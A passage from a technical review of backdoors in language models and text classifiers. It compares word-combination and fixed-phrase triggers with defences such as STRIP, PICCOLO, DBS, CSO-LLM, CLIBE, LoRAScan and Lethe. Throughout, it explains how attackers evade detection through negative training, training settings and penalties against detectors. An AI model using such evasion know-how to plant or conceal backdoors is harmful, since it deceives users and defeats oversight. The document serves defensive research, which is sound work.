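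| Model and keys | Non-toxic, sentence | Toxic, sentence | Non-toxic, random | Toxic, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, single noun | 43.5% | 5.5% | 90.3% | 65.8% |
| BERT, noun and verb | 44.1% | 58.8% | 91.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT, noun and adjective | 55.8% | 70.9% | 95.0% | 80.5% |
| XLNet, single noun | 52.0% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 52.3% |
| XLNet, noun and verb | 39.3% | 46.0% | 58.5% | 21.8% |
| XLNet, noun and adjective | 67.0% | 47.7% | 46.8% | 21.2% |

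(Zhang and colleagues describe the "toxic" column as toxic inputs when they discuss BERT, but as toxic targets when they discuss XLNet. These would be opposite attacks.)

On BERT with toxic inputs, STRIP caught only 5.5% of the single-noun triggers, about the same as its false alarm rate, but 58.8% and 70.9% of the two-word triggers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the "more complicated trigger patterns" of word pairs, but they don't explain why complexity should make a prediction more stable.

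XLNet's results also count against that explanation. Pairs had a higher detection rate than single nouns in all eight of the table's comparisons on BERT, but a lower rate in seven of the eight on XLNet. The large gap on BERT also depends on the unusually low 5.5%, since single nouns and noun-verb pairs had almost the same rate in the non-toxic column.

The survival calculation also doesn't explain why STRIP catches so many generated sentences with two keys. If STRIP used one mixture per input and the model needed both keys, STRIP should catch at most about 29% of the pairs: the 25% in which both keys survive, plus 5% of the others as false alarms. Every rate in the table for these sentences is well above that.

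One possible reason is that negative training used fluent sentences with one key, so the model may not have learned to ignore one key in a jumbled mixture of two comments. Surviving pieces of the generated sentence could also have contributed. Low entropy doesn't require the backdoor, because a mixture might contain strong evidence for one label. Sorting the mixtures by which keys survived and checking which label the model gave each one would show how much each explanation matters.

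With random insertion, the models may have learned the looser rule that responds to either key. That would explain why pairs are easier to catch than single nouns on BERT, but not the XLNet result.

STRIP is also unreliable against simpler triggers. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) set it to allow about 5% false alarms. It missed 97.99% of inputs with a rare-word trigger on short film reviews, but only 10.82% on the longer IMDB reviews. Because results can vary this much between datasets, it is risky to draw conclusions about word-combination triggers from just one.

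Huang and colleagues tested STRIP on the version of their attack that combines a word in the question with a red square in the picture. They overlaid the picture with clean ones and left the question unchanged. STRIP detected less than 30% of the poisoned inputs at a false alarm rate of 10%. The researchers suggest that the question often determines the answer even for clean pictures, so a stable answer is weak evidence of a trigger.

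RAP avoids the survival problem by adding a word instead of removing any, so all the keys stay in place. The defender adjusts the embedding of a rare word so that adding it lowers the model's confidence on clean texts but has little effect when a trigger is present. On three sets of reviews, with a false alarm rate of about 1%, RAP missed at most 1.35% of fixed-sentence triggers, while ONION missed over 99%. The study did not test combinations. RAP barely weakened the attack with "dormant", so its success with fixed sentences doesn't extend to every natural trigger.

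### Triggers that belong to the subject

In December 2025, Afane and colleagues tested single triggers that suit the subject of the text, much as "screenplay" suits a film review. They created three scenarios:

- In ViralApp, the name of an invented social media platform, "TikTalk", makes a mental health classifier label people with social media addiction as psychologically healthy.
- In Fever, the word "fever" pushes a diagnostic classifier towards conditions related to high blood pressure.
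- In Referral, words about eyesight make a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider and add a booking link.

Their own defence, SCOUT, applies a deletion test to the training data instead of incoming messages. It first trains a small temporary classifier. For each training example with the label under suspicion, it deletes each word in turn and measures how far that label's logit falls. It then averages each word's score over all the examples that contain it, and removes the examples with the highest-scoring words. The developer trains the final model on what remains.

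The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the two classification scenarios. MDP hides words and measures how much the model's internal representation changes, while BTU looks for unusual changes in word embeddings.

| Scenario and model | No defence | ONION | STRIP | MDP | BTU | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViralApp, DistilBERT | 100% | 67.22% | 92.67% | 45.82% | 73.19% | 44.18% |
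| ViralApp, RoBERTa-tiny | 94.58% | 68.34% | 89.73% | 31.26% | 65.47% | 28.84% |
| ViralApp, MobileBERT | 100% | 76.45% | 85.62% | 22.38% | 69.84% | 24.72% |
| Fever, DistilBERT | 94.18% | 72.56% | 69.34% | 65.17% | 36.92% | 31.42% |
| Fever, RoBERTa-tiny | 68.75% | 51.48% | 26.92% | 49.23% | 24.61% | 28.38% |
| Fever, MobileBERT | 95.82% | 68.49% | 77.16% | 43.87% | 42.35% | 24.64% |

In Referral, which used seven small chat models, ASR was 30.67–100% without a defence and 0–52.28% with SCOUT. Across all 13 tests, SCOUT had the lowest ASR in nine and tied with ONION in one. This doesn't support Afane and colleagues' statement that SCOUT consistently outperforms the other defences, though it is a good result. With SCOUT, the attack still worked more than a quarter of the time in most tests.

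The results confirm that fluency tests are poor at detecting trigger words that fit the subject. ONION left ASR above 50% in all six classification tests. But these triggers are single words or terms, so the study doesn't show whether SCOUT can detect a combination. "Fever" also has the same drawback as "screenplay", since patients often use the word.

SCOUT could be weaker against a combination of trigger words because it averages each word's effect across reviews. In the SOS training set for IMDB, about 1,150 poisoned reviews contain "friends" together with both other keys. About 2,300 more positive reviews, added for negative training, contain "friends" with only one other key. Deleting "friends" should lower the positive logit sharply in the first group and hardly at all in the second. Averaged over both groups, its score would be about a third of its effect in a complete trigger, and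 clean reviews that mention friends would lower it further. A defender could also check each word's largest effects, but ordinary words that strongly affect sentiment, such as "tedious", would then score highly too.

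## Why is a combination hard to recover from the model itself?

A deletion test needs a text that contains the trigger, but someone who has just downloaded a model usually has only the model and a few clean texts. Trigger inversion means searching for the trigger using only these.

The defender picks a label y_T that an attacker might want, then looks for words t that push clean texts with other labels towards it:

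t\* = argmin over t of E[ L(f(x + t), y_T) ], averaged over clean texts x with y ≠ y_T

The loss L is low when the model f gives the label y_T a high probability. The defender repeats the search for every label. If a few neutral words make the model assign nearly all the texts to one label, the model probably has a backdoor.

Word combinations are hard to find by searching the model because there are so many of them, and because a model with negative training gives little sign that the search has found one of the trigger words.

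### How long would it take to try everything?

Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 words and a computer tests 1,000 candidates a second.

| Keys | Possible combinations, in any order | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 30,000 × 29,999 / 2, or about 450 million | about 5.2 days |
| 3 | 30,000 × 29,999 × 29,998 / 6, or about 4.5 trillion | about 143 years |

A thousand such computers would get through the triples in about seven weeks, so a rich defender could search for three keys. A fourth key would raise the time on one computer to about a million years. These times are underestimates, because the defender has to try each candidate on several texts. At 1,000 texts a second and 20 texts per candidate, one computer would need 104 days for the pairs alone.

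### Why an optimised embedding may not be a word

A defender can search faster with gradients, which give the direction to change each number in an inserted word's embedding to lower the loss. Each step can therefore adjust all 768 numbers of a BERT embedding at once, without testing each word.

A gradient search for the trigger may end at a point in embedding space that matches no word. BERT has embeddings for about 30,000 tokens, which fill only a tiny part of the space, and the model was not trained on the points in between. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a model with the trigger "immensity". A gradient search found an embedding that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, an ASR of 1.0. The nearest real word, "lankan", had an ASR of only 0.25.

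Searching over tokens didn't recover the trigger. BERT splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", and an earlier method that optimised three tokens separately produced "im", "van" and "duty". These reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.7 but don't form a word.

### How negative training removes the foothold

A defender could also start with the single words that have the largest effect and add more words to them. Suppose the search keeps the best 20 candidates at each step and tries every other word in every position. Finding a three-word trigger then takes about 3 million tests, or 50 minutes at the speed assumed above.

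This works only if at least one key stands out on its own. In the earlier two-word score with weights of 6, one key doesn't change the label, but it still raises the score from −9 to −3, and a search that reads scores would notice. Another invented score removes even this trace:

score = −9 + 12ab

This model gives the same labels, but a single key leaves its score at −9. Negative training pushes a model toward this behavior, because if one key raised the score by itself, the model would be less certain about negative reviews that contain only that key.

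Each key would then look like any other neutral word. If such words were ranked at random, at least one of two keys would be in the top 20 of 30,000 in about one search out of 750. SOS, the three-word attack by Yang and colleagues, also trains the model not to react when only two of the three keys are present. The search might therefore make no measurable progress until it had all three.

Gradient-based search has the same difficulty. With this score, the slope for the first key is 12b, which is zero when the second key is absent. If the search starts from an even blend of all 30,000 words, the second key makes up only 1/30,000 of the blend, so the slope is 0.0004. In the version with weights of 6, the slope is 6.

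### Neural Cleanse on TrojanLM

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of search on TrojanLM by adapting Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign all images of one class to another. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor.

For text, they inserted one unknown embedding at random positions in 100 clean comments and optimised it for 1,000 steps. They ran 20 of these searches in parallel and listed the real words nearest to the results. The table shows how often a key was among the ten nearest words, both for models trained on randomly inserted keys and for models trained on generated sentences.

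| Model and keys | Random insertion | TrojanLM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, single noun | 75% | 25% |
| BERT, noun and verb | 75% | 19% |
| BERT, noun and adjective | 81% | 31% |
| XLNet, single noun | 88% | 38% |
| XLNet, noun and verb | 13% | 6% |
| XLNet, noun and adjective | 25% | 6% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated trigger and negative training caused the fall from 75% to 19% for noun-verb pairs. But single nouns have no partial triggers to use in negative training, and their rate on BERT fell almost as much, from 75% to 25%. The generated sentence probably explains most of the drop. If the model has partly learned to recognise such sentences, it should react less to a noun that appears without one.

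The XLNet results are some evidence that pairs are inherently harder to recover. Even with random insertion, the search found far fewer keys from pairs than from single nouns. But BERT showed no such gap, and the samples are small. The rates for pairs are all multiples of one sixteenth, which would fit four pairs, two keys per pair and two attack directions. If so, 19% is three keys out of 16.

The search also optimised only one word at a time, which is a poor way to look for a pair. Optimising two embeddings together would have been a fairer test.

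### T-Miner: a generator that looks for triggers

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021), the source of the "screenplay" example, trains a second network, a generator, to look for triggers. The generator rewrites a text so that the suspect classifier gives it a different label, while keeping most of the original words. It needs no clean reviews because its inputs are strings of random words from the classifier's vocabulary.

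Another term in the training loss penalises the generator for making different additions to different texts, since a trigger should work in any text. Without this term, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

T-Miner keeps the additions that change the label of at least 60% of a set of random texts. It then reports a backdoor if the classifier's last hidden layer represents any of these additions very differently from ordinary random phrases.

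It caught all 240 backdoored models in the main test and raised three false alarms on 240 clean ones. The reported accuracy of 98.75% matches the share of clean models it cleared. Over all 480 models, accuracy would be 99.4%.

T-Miner seldom recovered a whole trigger. Among 60 models with three-word triggers, it found one word in 40 models, two words in 18 and all three in 2. It recovered "stuffed" from the trigger "white stuffed meatballs" and combined it with other words to form "goto stuffed wonderful". That phrase changed the label of 98% of the random texts.

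A fragment is useful here because it still affects the classifier, which had no training on partial triggers. Azizi and colleagues also tested models without such training, scattering three keys through each text. T-Miner caught all 50 models, so scattering the keys does not by itself hide them.

Triggers made of common words were harder to find. T-Miner missed 25 of 150 models whose triggers were two to four very frequent words. It caught the other 125, but in 63 of them it recovered none of the trigger words and flagged other phrases instead.

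Most of these classifiers were older recurrent networks. When Liu and colleagues ran T-Miner on larger transformers such as BERT and GPT-2, its accuracy was 43–59%, about as good as guessing.

### PICCOLO: finding some of the words

PICCOLO represents an unknown word as 7,000 probabilities, one for each word in a list of common English words. A fixed table converts words to tokens, so the search always adjusts the tokens "im", "men" and "sity" together. This was enough to recover the word "immensity".

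The method then tries the likeliest words alone and in pairs. If any of them has an ASR above 90%, it reports a backdoor. Otherwise, it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to one of the words:

1. Insert the word into half of a set of sentences and leave it out of the rest.
2. Train a simple linear classifier to detect the word from the model's final representation of each sentence. Its weights, θ, show where the model records the word's presence.
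3. Vary each number in that representation and measure how much the label scores change. This gives the importance I of each number.
4. Calculate d = Σ θ_i × I_i, and report a backdoor if d exceeds 170.

A high d means the model computes the label from the same numbers that record the word. The defender therefore doesn't need a working trigger, and a single word from the trigger may be enough.

One model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it worked well. The words "discern", "belief" and "commentator" worked together, but the search had ranked "commentator" only 330th. The top 330 words form 5.9 million triples. PICCOLO didn't need to try them all, because "belief" alone scored 193, while the highest score in a clean comparison model was 119.

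PICCOLO makes progress on the problem of combinations. On a test set from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, its accuracy was 91.7% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 89.6% for GPT-2. Without the sensitivity test, accuracy fell to 78.3% and 75.5%, mainly because PICCOLO missed more backdoors.

Models with long, meaningful trigger phrases were harder to detect. PICCOLO detected 84% of the models with phrase triggers in TrojAI's round 6, where the phrases were random words, but 68% in round 5, where some were sentences of over 30 words.

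### Would PICCOLO's test survive negative training?

Liu and colleagues explain why the sensitivity test should work. In ordinary poisoned data, texts with the trigger have the attacker's label and texts without it don't, so learning the backdoor is much like learning to detect any one of the trigger words.

Negative training breaks this resemblance. In the SOS data for IMDB, only about a third of the negative reviews with "friends" inserted get the attacker's label, whereas all of them would without the partial-trigger examples.

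The test could still work. A model that requires "friends" must represent the word somewhere, and with weights of 6 the score still depends on it, though half as much as with weights of 12. But the margin for detection is narrow, since a fall of 12% would have taken "belief" below the threshold. The model's earlier layers might also merge the keys into one signal, as happened with the Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B, and the final representation might then record the combination without giving any single key much weight.

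The paper tests four attacks by someone who knows how PICCOLO works, and none of them uses partial-trigger examples:

- **Words missing from PICCOLO's list** lowered detection to 53–58%. Larger lists brought it back to 83–87%.
- **Several independent triggers**, each tied to different numbers in the representation, left detection at 88% or higher.
- **A training penalty on d** left detection at 90% or higher in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, ASR was only 46%.
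- **A training penalty on recovering the trigger words** left detection at 80% or higher as long as ASR stayed above 70%.

The penalty on d comes closest, but it only discourages the model from relying on a trigger word. Negative training also teaches the model another rule, and SOS kept an ASR above 95% with this extra training. The results for penalties therefore don't show how well PICCOLO would work against SOS.

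PICCOLO's accuracy was at least 90% on an attack called Combination Lock, and it found trigger words with an attack success rate of 1.0 in the models it examined. These results don't show that PICCOLO can recover a word combination because, despite its name, Combination Lock replaces words with synonyms throughout a text and doesn't require a set of chosen words.

### DBS: a direct test on SOS

The best evidence on negative training comes from another search method, DBS. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, start with a blend of every token in the vocabulary and gradually force it towards real tokens. Each position in the candidate trigger has the embedding

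Σ α_j e(c_j), with α_j = exp(w_j / λ) / Σ_k exp(w_k / λ)

Here e(c_j) is the embedding of token j, w_j is a number that the search adjusts, and λ is the temperature. If one token's w is 1 higher than another's, its share is 1.6 times as large at a temperature of 2 and about 22,000 times as large at 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the search produce real tokens instead of meaningless blends, but it also makes the search less smooth, so it gets stuck at poor candidates.

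DBS begins at a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is low. A loss that stays high indicates a dead end, because the true trigger should always have a very low loss. In that case, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, adds random noise and searches again.

DBS classified TrojAI models for three language tasks with 90.5–97.5% accuracy. It was then tested on 20 models with SOS backdoors and 20 clean ones, all trained on IMDB, and classified 35 of the 40 correctly (87.5%). Its accuracy was 95% for an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger and 100% for Combination Lock.

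Shen and colleagues explain that partial-trigger examples shrink the low-loss region around the true trigger, leaving a smaller region for the search to find. DBS still did fairly well, possibly because it optimises several tokens together and so doesn't depend on one key standing out first.

The 87.5% is probably somewhat optimistic. It depends on a loss threshold of 1, compared with 0.3 for the other two attacks, and the researchers appear to have chosen that threshold using the same 40 models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 95%. They also don't report whether DBS recovered "friends", "cinema" or "weekend", or other words that also worked. Still, the result shows that negative training makes inversion harder but doesn't prevent it.

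### Building a phrase from single tokens

More recent methods again extend the best single words, but try to choose them better. Words such as "magnificent" make almost any model more likely to classify a review as positive, so they can push the real trigger far down the ranking.

In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) penalise candidate triggers whose internal representation resembles that of clean texts with the target label. They also exclude the most obviously positive or negative tokens before searching. They keep the 20 best candidates at each length, up to three tokens.

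They tested it on five clean and five poisoned copies of the small FLAN-T5 model, with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in every poisoned model. They list three-token results for two of these models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. Their detection scores separated the poisoned models from the clean ones.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, improved the penalty. For each candidate z and target label t, they calculate:

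J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ C_t(z)

M is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so it is low when the candidate works as a trigger. C measures whether the candidate changes a text's internal representation in the same direction as a genuine change of label would. The word "magnificent" has a high C because it moves the representation of a bad review towards those of good reviews. A planted trigger should change the predicted label without this shift, so its C should be low. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for a high C.

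In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", M alone ranked "seriously" 830th, while "Effective" came first. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. (The published scores don't reproduce every rank. "MUST" has a better total than "infectious" but a lower place.)

The table shows how many of ten poisoned models each method detected. The classifier was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, sorting questions into seven topics. One version of CSO-LLM searches over tokens and the other over embeddings. The last column shows false alarms on ten clean models.

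| Method | Phrase, correct labels | Phrase, false labels | "mb", correct labels | "mb", false labels | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, tokens | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| DBS | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The token search also recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens in one set of models with the phrase and all 30 in the other, while DBS recovered none in the first set and one in the second. DBS and PICCOLO date from 2022, and their designers set the thresholds on much smaller models, so their settings may explain part of the gap.

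The token search took 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours, on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with two labels. The embedding search took 20 minutes but doesn't recover the words.

Neither paper tests scattered keys or a model with negative training. In both, the candidate trigger is one continuous phrase in a fixed place. The search also relies on "seriously" having some effect by itself, which it did in the earlier experiments by Raghuram and colleagues. The penalty can raise the rank of a weak signal, but it can't help if negative training has removed the signal.

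An attacker can also exploit the penalty to defeat the search. When Li and colleagues used the trigger "fabulous magnificent", both versions of CSO-LLM missed all ten models. However, other words could activate the backdoor by accident, as 20 other positive words had a median ASR of 42%. ONION, the fluency filter, also found both trigger words. Partial-trigger examples might reduce the accidental activations, but Li and colleagues didn't try them.

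### How intensively the attacker trains

Detection also depends on ordinary training settings, even for simple triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, using two datasets and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure.

| Training | Poisoned examples | Learning rate | When training stopped |
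|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | At an ASR of 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | At an ASR of 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

The detectors tested were PICCOLO, DBS and one that examines weights. Conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. Conservative training worked better against PICCOLO, and aggressive training worked better against DBS.

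Yan and colleagues examined the loss around one sentence trigger. After conservative training, the gradients still pointed towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A detector that expects a very low loss could therefore find the trigger and still reject it. After aggressive training, the loss was low at the trigger but almost flat around it, so the gradients did little to guide the search.

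Negative training probably has a similar effect to aggressive training, since it teaches the model to ignore inputs close to the trigger. An attacker could use both, but the study includes no partial triggers. The study does show that a detector's accuracy on a standard set of models is a poor guide to how well it will work against an attacker who can choose the settings. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models in one TrojAI set, but almost none of the researchers' own moderately trained film-review models.

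### What TrojAI learned about inversion

TrojAI ran for several years and tested detectors on models that the detectors' designers had not seen. In their final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. PICCOLO ranked first in two of the text rounds. Inversion needed much more computation than statistical checks on the weights, but those checks became less effective on large models.

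The programme also found that clean models can have "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data and that work much like planted triggers. T-Miner's three false alarms were natural trojans from phrases such as "delicious gem phenomenal", whose words were very common in positive restaurant reviews. Finding words that change the label therefore does not prove that someone planted them.

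The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs and triggers can be too subtle. This claim is too strong for classifiers, given CSO-LLM's later results on a 4-billion-parameter model. It is more convincing for chatbots, which can give any answer, so the defender has no short list of outputs to search for.

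One method perfectly separated clean from backdoored models in a 2024 round on large language models. It looks for sequences that a model has memorised unusually well, assuming that the trigger and the attacker's output form a rare, fixed sequence. Combination triggers don't fit that assumption because their keys are scattered through varied sentences.

Another team in the programme designed an attack, GRASP, to defeat inversion. It changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger so that gradient searches no longer find it. The backdoor remains effective.

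The programme's most encouraging result for combinations came from models that answer questions about pictures. Their backdoors required two keys, one in the question and one in the picture. The TIJO method, which searches for both together, raised the detection score from 0.6 to 0.92. This score is the probability that a random backdoored model looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Requiring both keys therefore did not prevent detection once the search covered both. But the defenders knew there was one key of each kind, and pixels, unlike words, can change gradually, which suits a gradient search. A defender facing SOS has to find several words without knowing how many there are.

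## Which defences work without finding the trigger words?

A defender who can't reconstruct a trigger can still look for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights or internal activity, or try to weaken the backdoor. Lethe, which weakens backdoors, has the best evidence of working against word combinations, and CLIBE, which detects backdoors, has the best evidence of working against generated sentences.

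### CLIBE: disturbing the weights instead of the text

Trigger inversion assumes that some fixed words will activate the backdoor in most texts. If a language model writes a new trigger sentence for each text, there may be no such words. Yet inversion methods have had some success with triggers whose wording varies, such as the sentence structures used to test DBS.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, argue that such results depend on which clean texts the defender uses. PICCOLO and DBS can find words that change the labels of certain sets of texts, but not of most sets. Zeng and colleagues calculate that if the defender picks texts at random, the search has less than a 5% chance of reaching an 80% success rate. To pick suitable texts deliberately, the defender would already have to know the trigger.

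CLIBE makes small changes to the model's weights instead. A backdoored model has components that can produce the attacker's label whatever the text is about, but they are normally inactive without the trigger. A small change to the weights might activate them. If so, a change chosen to relabel a few texts should also relabel many others. In a clean model, such a change should relabel fewer other texts.

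The test has five steps:

1. Collect texts that the model classifies with high confidence, such as 90% or more.
2. Choose a starting label s and a possible attacker's label t, and take a few texts with label s.
3. Search for a small change to three weight matrices in one attention layer that makes the model give those texts the label t.
4. Run the altered model on other texts with label s. For each one, subtract the highest of the other logits from the logit for t.
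5. Repeat this for every pair of labels.

A large enough change could make any model give every text the same label, so CLIBE limits the size of the change. It also lets the altered layer affect only ten tokens of each text, because otherwise the search soon finds changes that work only for the few texts it started with.

CLIBE then sorts the differences from step 4 into intervals and calculates the entropy of their distribution, as STRIP does for a model's predictions. Low entropy means that the altered model treats nearly all the texts alike, which suggests that a single mechanism determines the label. CLIBE reports a backdoor if the lowest entropy for any pair of labels falls below a threshold. An average of the differences would be easier to evade because an attacker could train the backdoor to give its label with only 60% confidence.

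Zeng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for a small two-layer network trained on artificial data. They show that a small change to the weights can make the backdoored network misclassify texts, but no small change does this to the clean network. The proof covers ordinary poisoning, without negative training.

The CLIBE paper tested its detector on the generated-continuation triggers designed by Li and colleagues, and on triggers based on writing style and sentence structure. The detector's average F1 score across four classification tasks was above 0.90. F1 combines the share of backdoored models that a test catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If those shares are equal and half of the models have backdoors, a score of 0.90 means the test misses 10% of the backdoored models and raises false alarms on 10% of the clean ones.

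CLIBE scanned 49 popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face and flagged one as probably backdoored. The researchers sent the site evidence of the model's behaviour.

The defender needs the model's weights and some texts related to its task, but doesn't need the original model or its training data. Texts written by ChatGPT also worked.

Three attacks designed to evade CLIBE failed, one aimed at its entropy score and two at its search for weight changes. An attacker could also use negative training, as NURA does with its borrowed sentences. This training might make the backdoor harder to activate with a general change to the weights, so CLIBE's good result on generated continuations may not extend to NURA.

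CLIBE's main results also don't cover word combinations. Zeng and colleagues group SOS and TrojanLM with fixed-trigger attacks, because their trigger words stay the same, and suggest adding trigger inversion to CLIBE for such attacks.

### LoRAScan: spikes in an add-on module

Developers often share a small add-on called a LoRA adapter instead of a whole fine-tuned model. The adapter leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a second term to a layer's output:

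output = W h + (α / r) B A h

Here h is the layer's input, and α sets the strength of the addition. Matrix A compresses the input to r numbers, and B expands them again. *LoRAScan* monitors the compressed numbers, on the assumption that a trigger makes them unusually large at a few token positions. For each place where the adapter connects to the model, it calculates:

s = M × log(1 + M / ā)

M is the largest activation across the prompt's tokens, and ā is the average. The defender first runs 40 clean prompts and keeps the 5% of places where s varies least. For each new prompt, the method compares s with its usual value at those places, averages the results, and rejects the prompt if this average is too high.

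The test covered 75 backdoored adapters for five chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method rejected 98.49% of prompts with triggers and 3.41% of clean prompts. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold should have rejected only about 0.1% of clean prompts. Forty prompts are probably too few to set such an extreme threshold accurately, and the test prompts may also have differed from those forty.

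The average covers five kinds of attack, including the composite attack by Huang and colleagues. *LoRAScan* gives no separate figure for that attack, but its totals are enough to calculate a minimum rejection rate. Each attack accounts for 2,495 of the 12,475 trigger prompts, and the method missed 188 prompts across all five. Even if all 188 were composite triggers, the method rejected 2,307 of the 2,495 composite prompts, or about 92%.

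That is a strong result, though the study doesn't report tests on prompts with only some of the keys. If a single key also causes a spike, the defence would reject prompts from innocent users who write it.

Generated sentences could be harder to catch because the signal may be spread over many tokens. In an invented example, a prompt has 50 tokens, each with an activation of 1, which gives a score of about 0.7. Raising one activation to 5 raises the score to 8.6, but spreading the same increase evenly over 20 tokens gives a score of only 0.9. The results for words and short phrases may therefore not carry over to a writing style.

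The defender needs the adapter separately from a trusted original model. The study doesn't test an attacker who knows the method, but mentions that such an attacker could penalise spikes during training.

### Reading a trigger word from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does recover part of the trigger, but without searching for inputs or even running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted fine-tuned model from those of the suspect. For each token k and layer l, it then calculates how strongly the difference acts on that token:

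σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖

ΔW is the difference in one weight matrix, and x_l(k) is the token's usual representation when it reaches layer l. The average is over the matrices that take the token's representation as input at layer l. The defender measures x_l(k) on the original model, which is safe to run.

A high score alone reveals little, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. For example, the scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual range in pairs of clean fine-tuned models, and returns the token that stands out most in the early layers.

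One trigger, "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a question, made the model agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The training data also contained decoy phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which came with honest answers. Khilar added them so that the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some opening phrase was special.

The decoys are a form of negative training. They train the model to answer honestly when only one of the words "Quartz" and "ledger" appears, so it has to respond to the two words together. The method still ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 backdoored models in the main test. For "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger". However, the 14 models used only six different phrases and had fewer than 400 million parameters.

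Deleting one token can be enough to stop the attack. When Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt in a test on six other phrases, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 5%, as expected if the backdoor needs both words.

These results give some reason to expect that the method could find a key from a scattered combination, since negative training did not hide the signal. But the words in these phrases were always adjacent at the start of the prompt, where an early layer can easily combine them. A model may combine scattered words in later layers, and the method normally reads only the first nine layers.

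Another problem is that, according to Khilar, the method works least well on common words. It also discards tokens of fewer than three letters. Deleting a common word such as "friends" from every prompt would also harm ordinary use more than deleting a rarer one such as "ledger".

Detecting SOS would need a different check, because it plants the backdoor in the keys' embeddings, which this method doesn't examine. According to Khilar, an earlier method called Fine-mixing compared BERT's embeddings before and after fine-tuning, adjusted for word frequency, and found that the embeddings of trigger words had changed far more than those of ordinary words. The same comparison might expose the three keys in SOS.

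The statistic can also detect whether a model has a backdoor. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the others. Once corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of them, but with only six clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be almost 40%.

An attacker who knows the method can easily defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's score to the training loss, the method failed on both triggers at every penalty strength. The backdoor kept an ASR of 100%, and clean accuracy didn't change. The trigger token still ranked first in at least one place in each model, so a list of the top token from each place would have included it, but might also have caused more false alarms.

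Another attacker left the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and then added harmless-looking changes to them. The defence failed on all 16 of these models. When the added changes were random noise, the backdoors kept an attack success rate of 100%.

### Lethe: blending in a clean model

A defender can also try to remove the backdoor without first checking whether there is one. *Lethe* is meant for a user who has paid an outside company to fine-tune a model and still has the original model and the training data. The user fine-tunes the original on about 10% of that data, after making sure that it is clean, and blends the result with the company's model. In its simplest form, the blend is:

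θ_merged = t × θ_clean + (1 − t) × θ_suspect

Here t sets the share of the clean model's weights. The default version follows a curve between the two models instead of a straight line. The method also picks keywords from each prompt and adds their dictionary definitions to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The invented two-word classifier shows why blending might work especially well on a combination. With weights of 6, the score is −9 + 6a + 6b, so a review with both keys scores +3. A clean classifier scores −9 whatever keys are present. An equal blend of the two scores −9 + 3a + 3b, so a review with both keys now scores −3 and gets the correct label. With the looser weights of 12, the blended score would still be +3. A smaller reduction in the weights is enough to disable a backdoor that only just activates when all its keys are present. Real models don't blend this neatly,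 so this is only a possible explanation.

The table shows the results for the composite attack on the Emotion messages and on film reviews (SST-2).

| Dataset and model | ASR without defence | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after *Lethe* | Clean accuracy before and after *Lethe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, GPT2-XL | 74.9% | 22.6% | 3.6% | 94.6% / 95.0% |
| Emotion, Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 3.1% | 91.3% / 93.0% |
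| Emotion, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100% | 96.2% | 1.2% | 93.0% / 93.4% |
| Film reviews, GPT2-XL | 100% | 100% | 3.6% | 91.6% / 90.0% |
| Film reviews, Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 6.6% | 91.4% / 93.9% |
| Film reviews, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100% | 88.0% | 3.3% | 90.2% / 91.0% |

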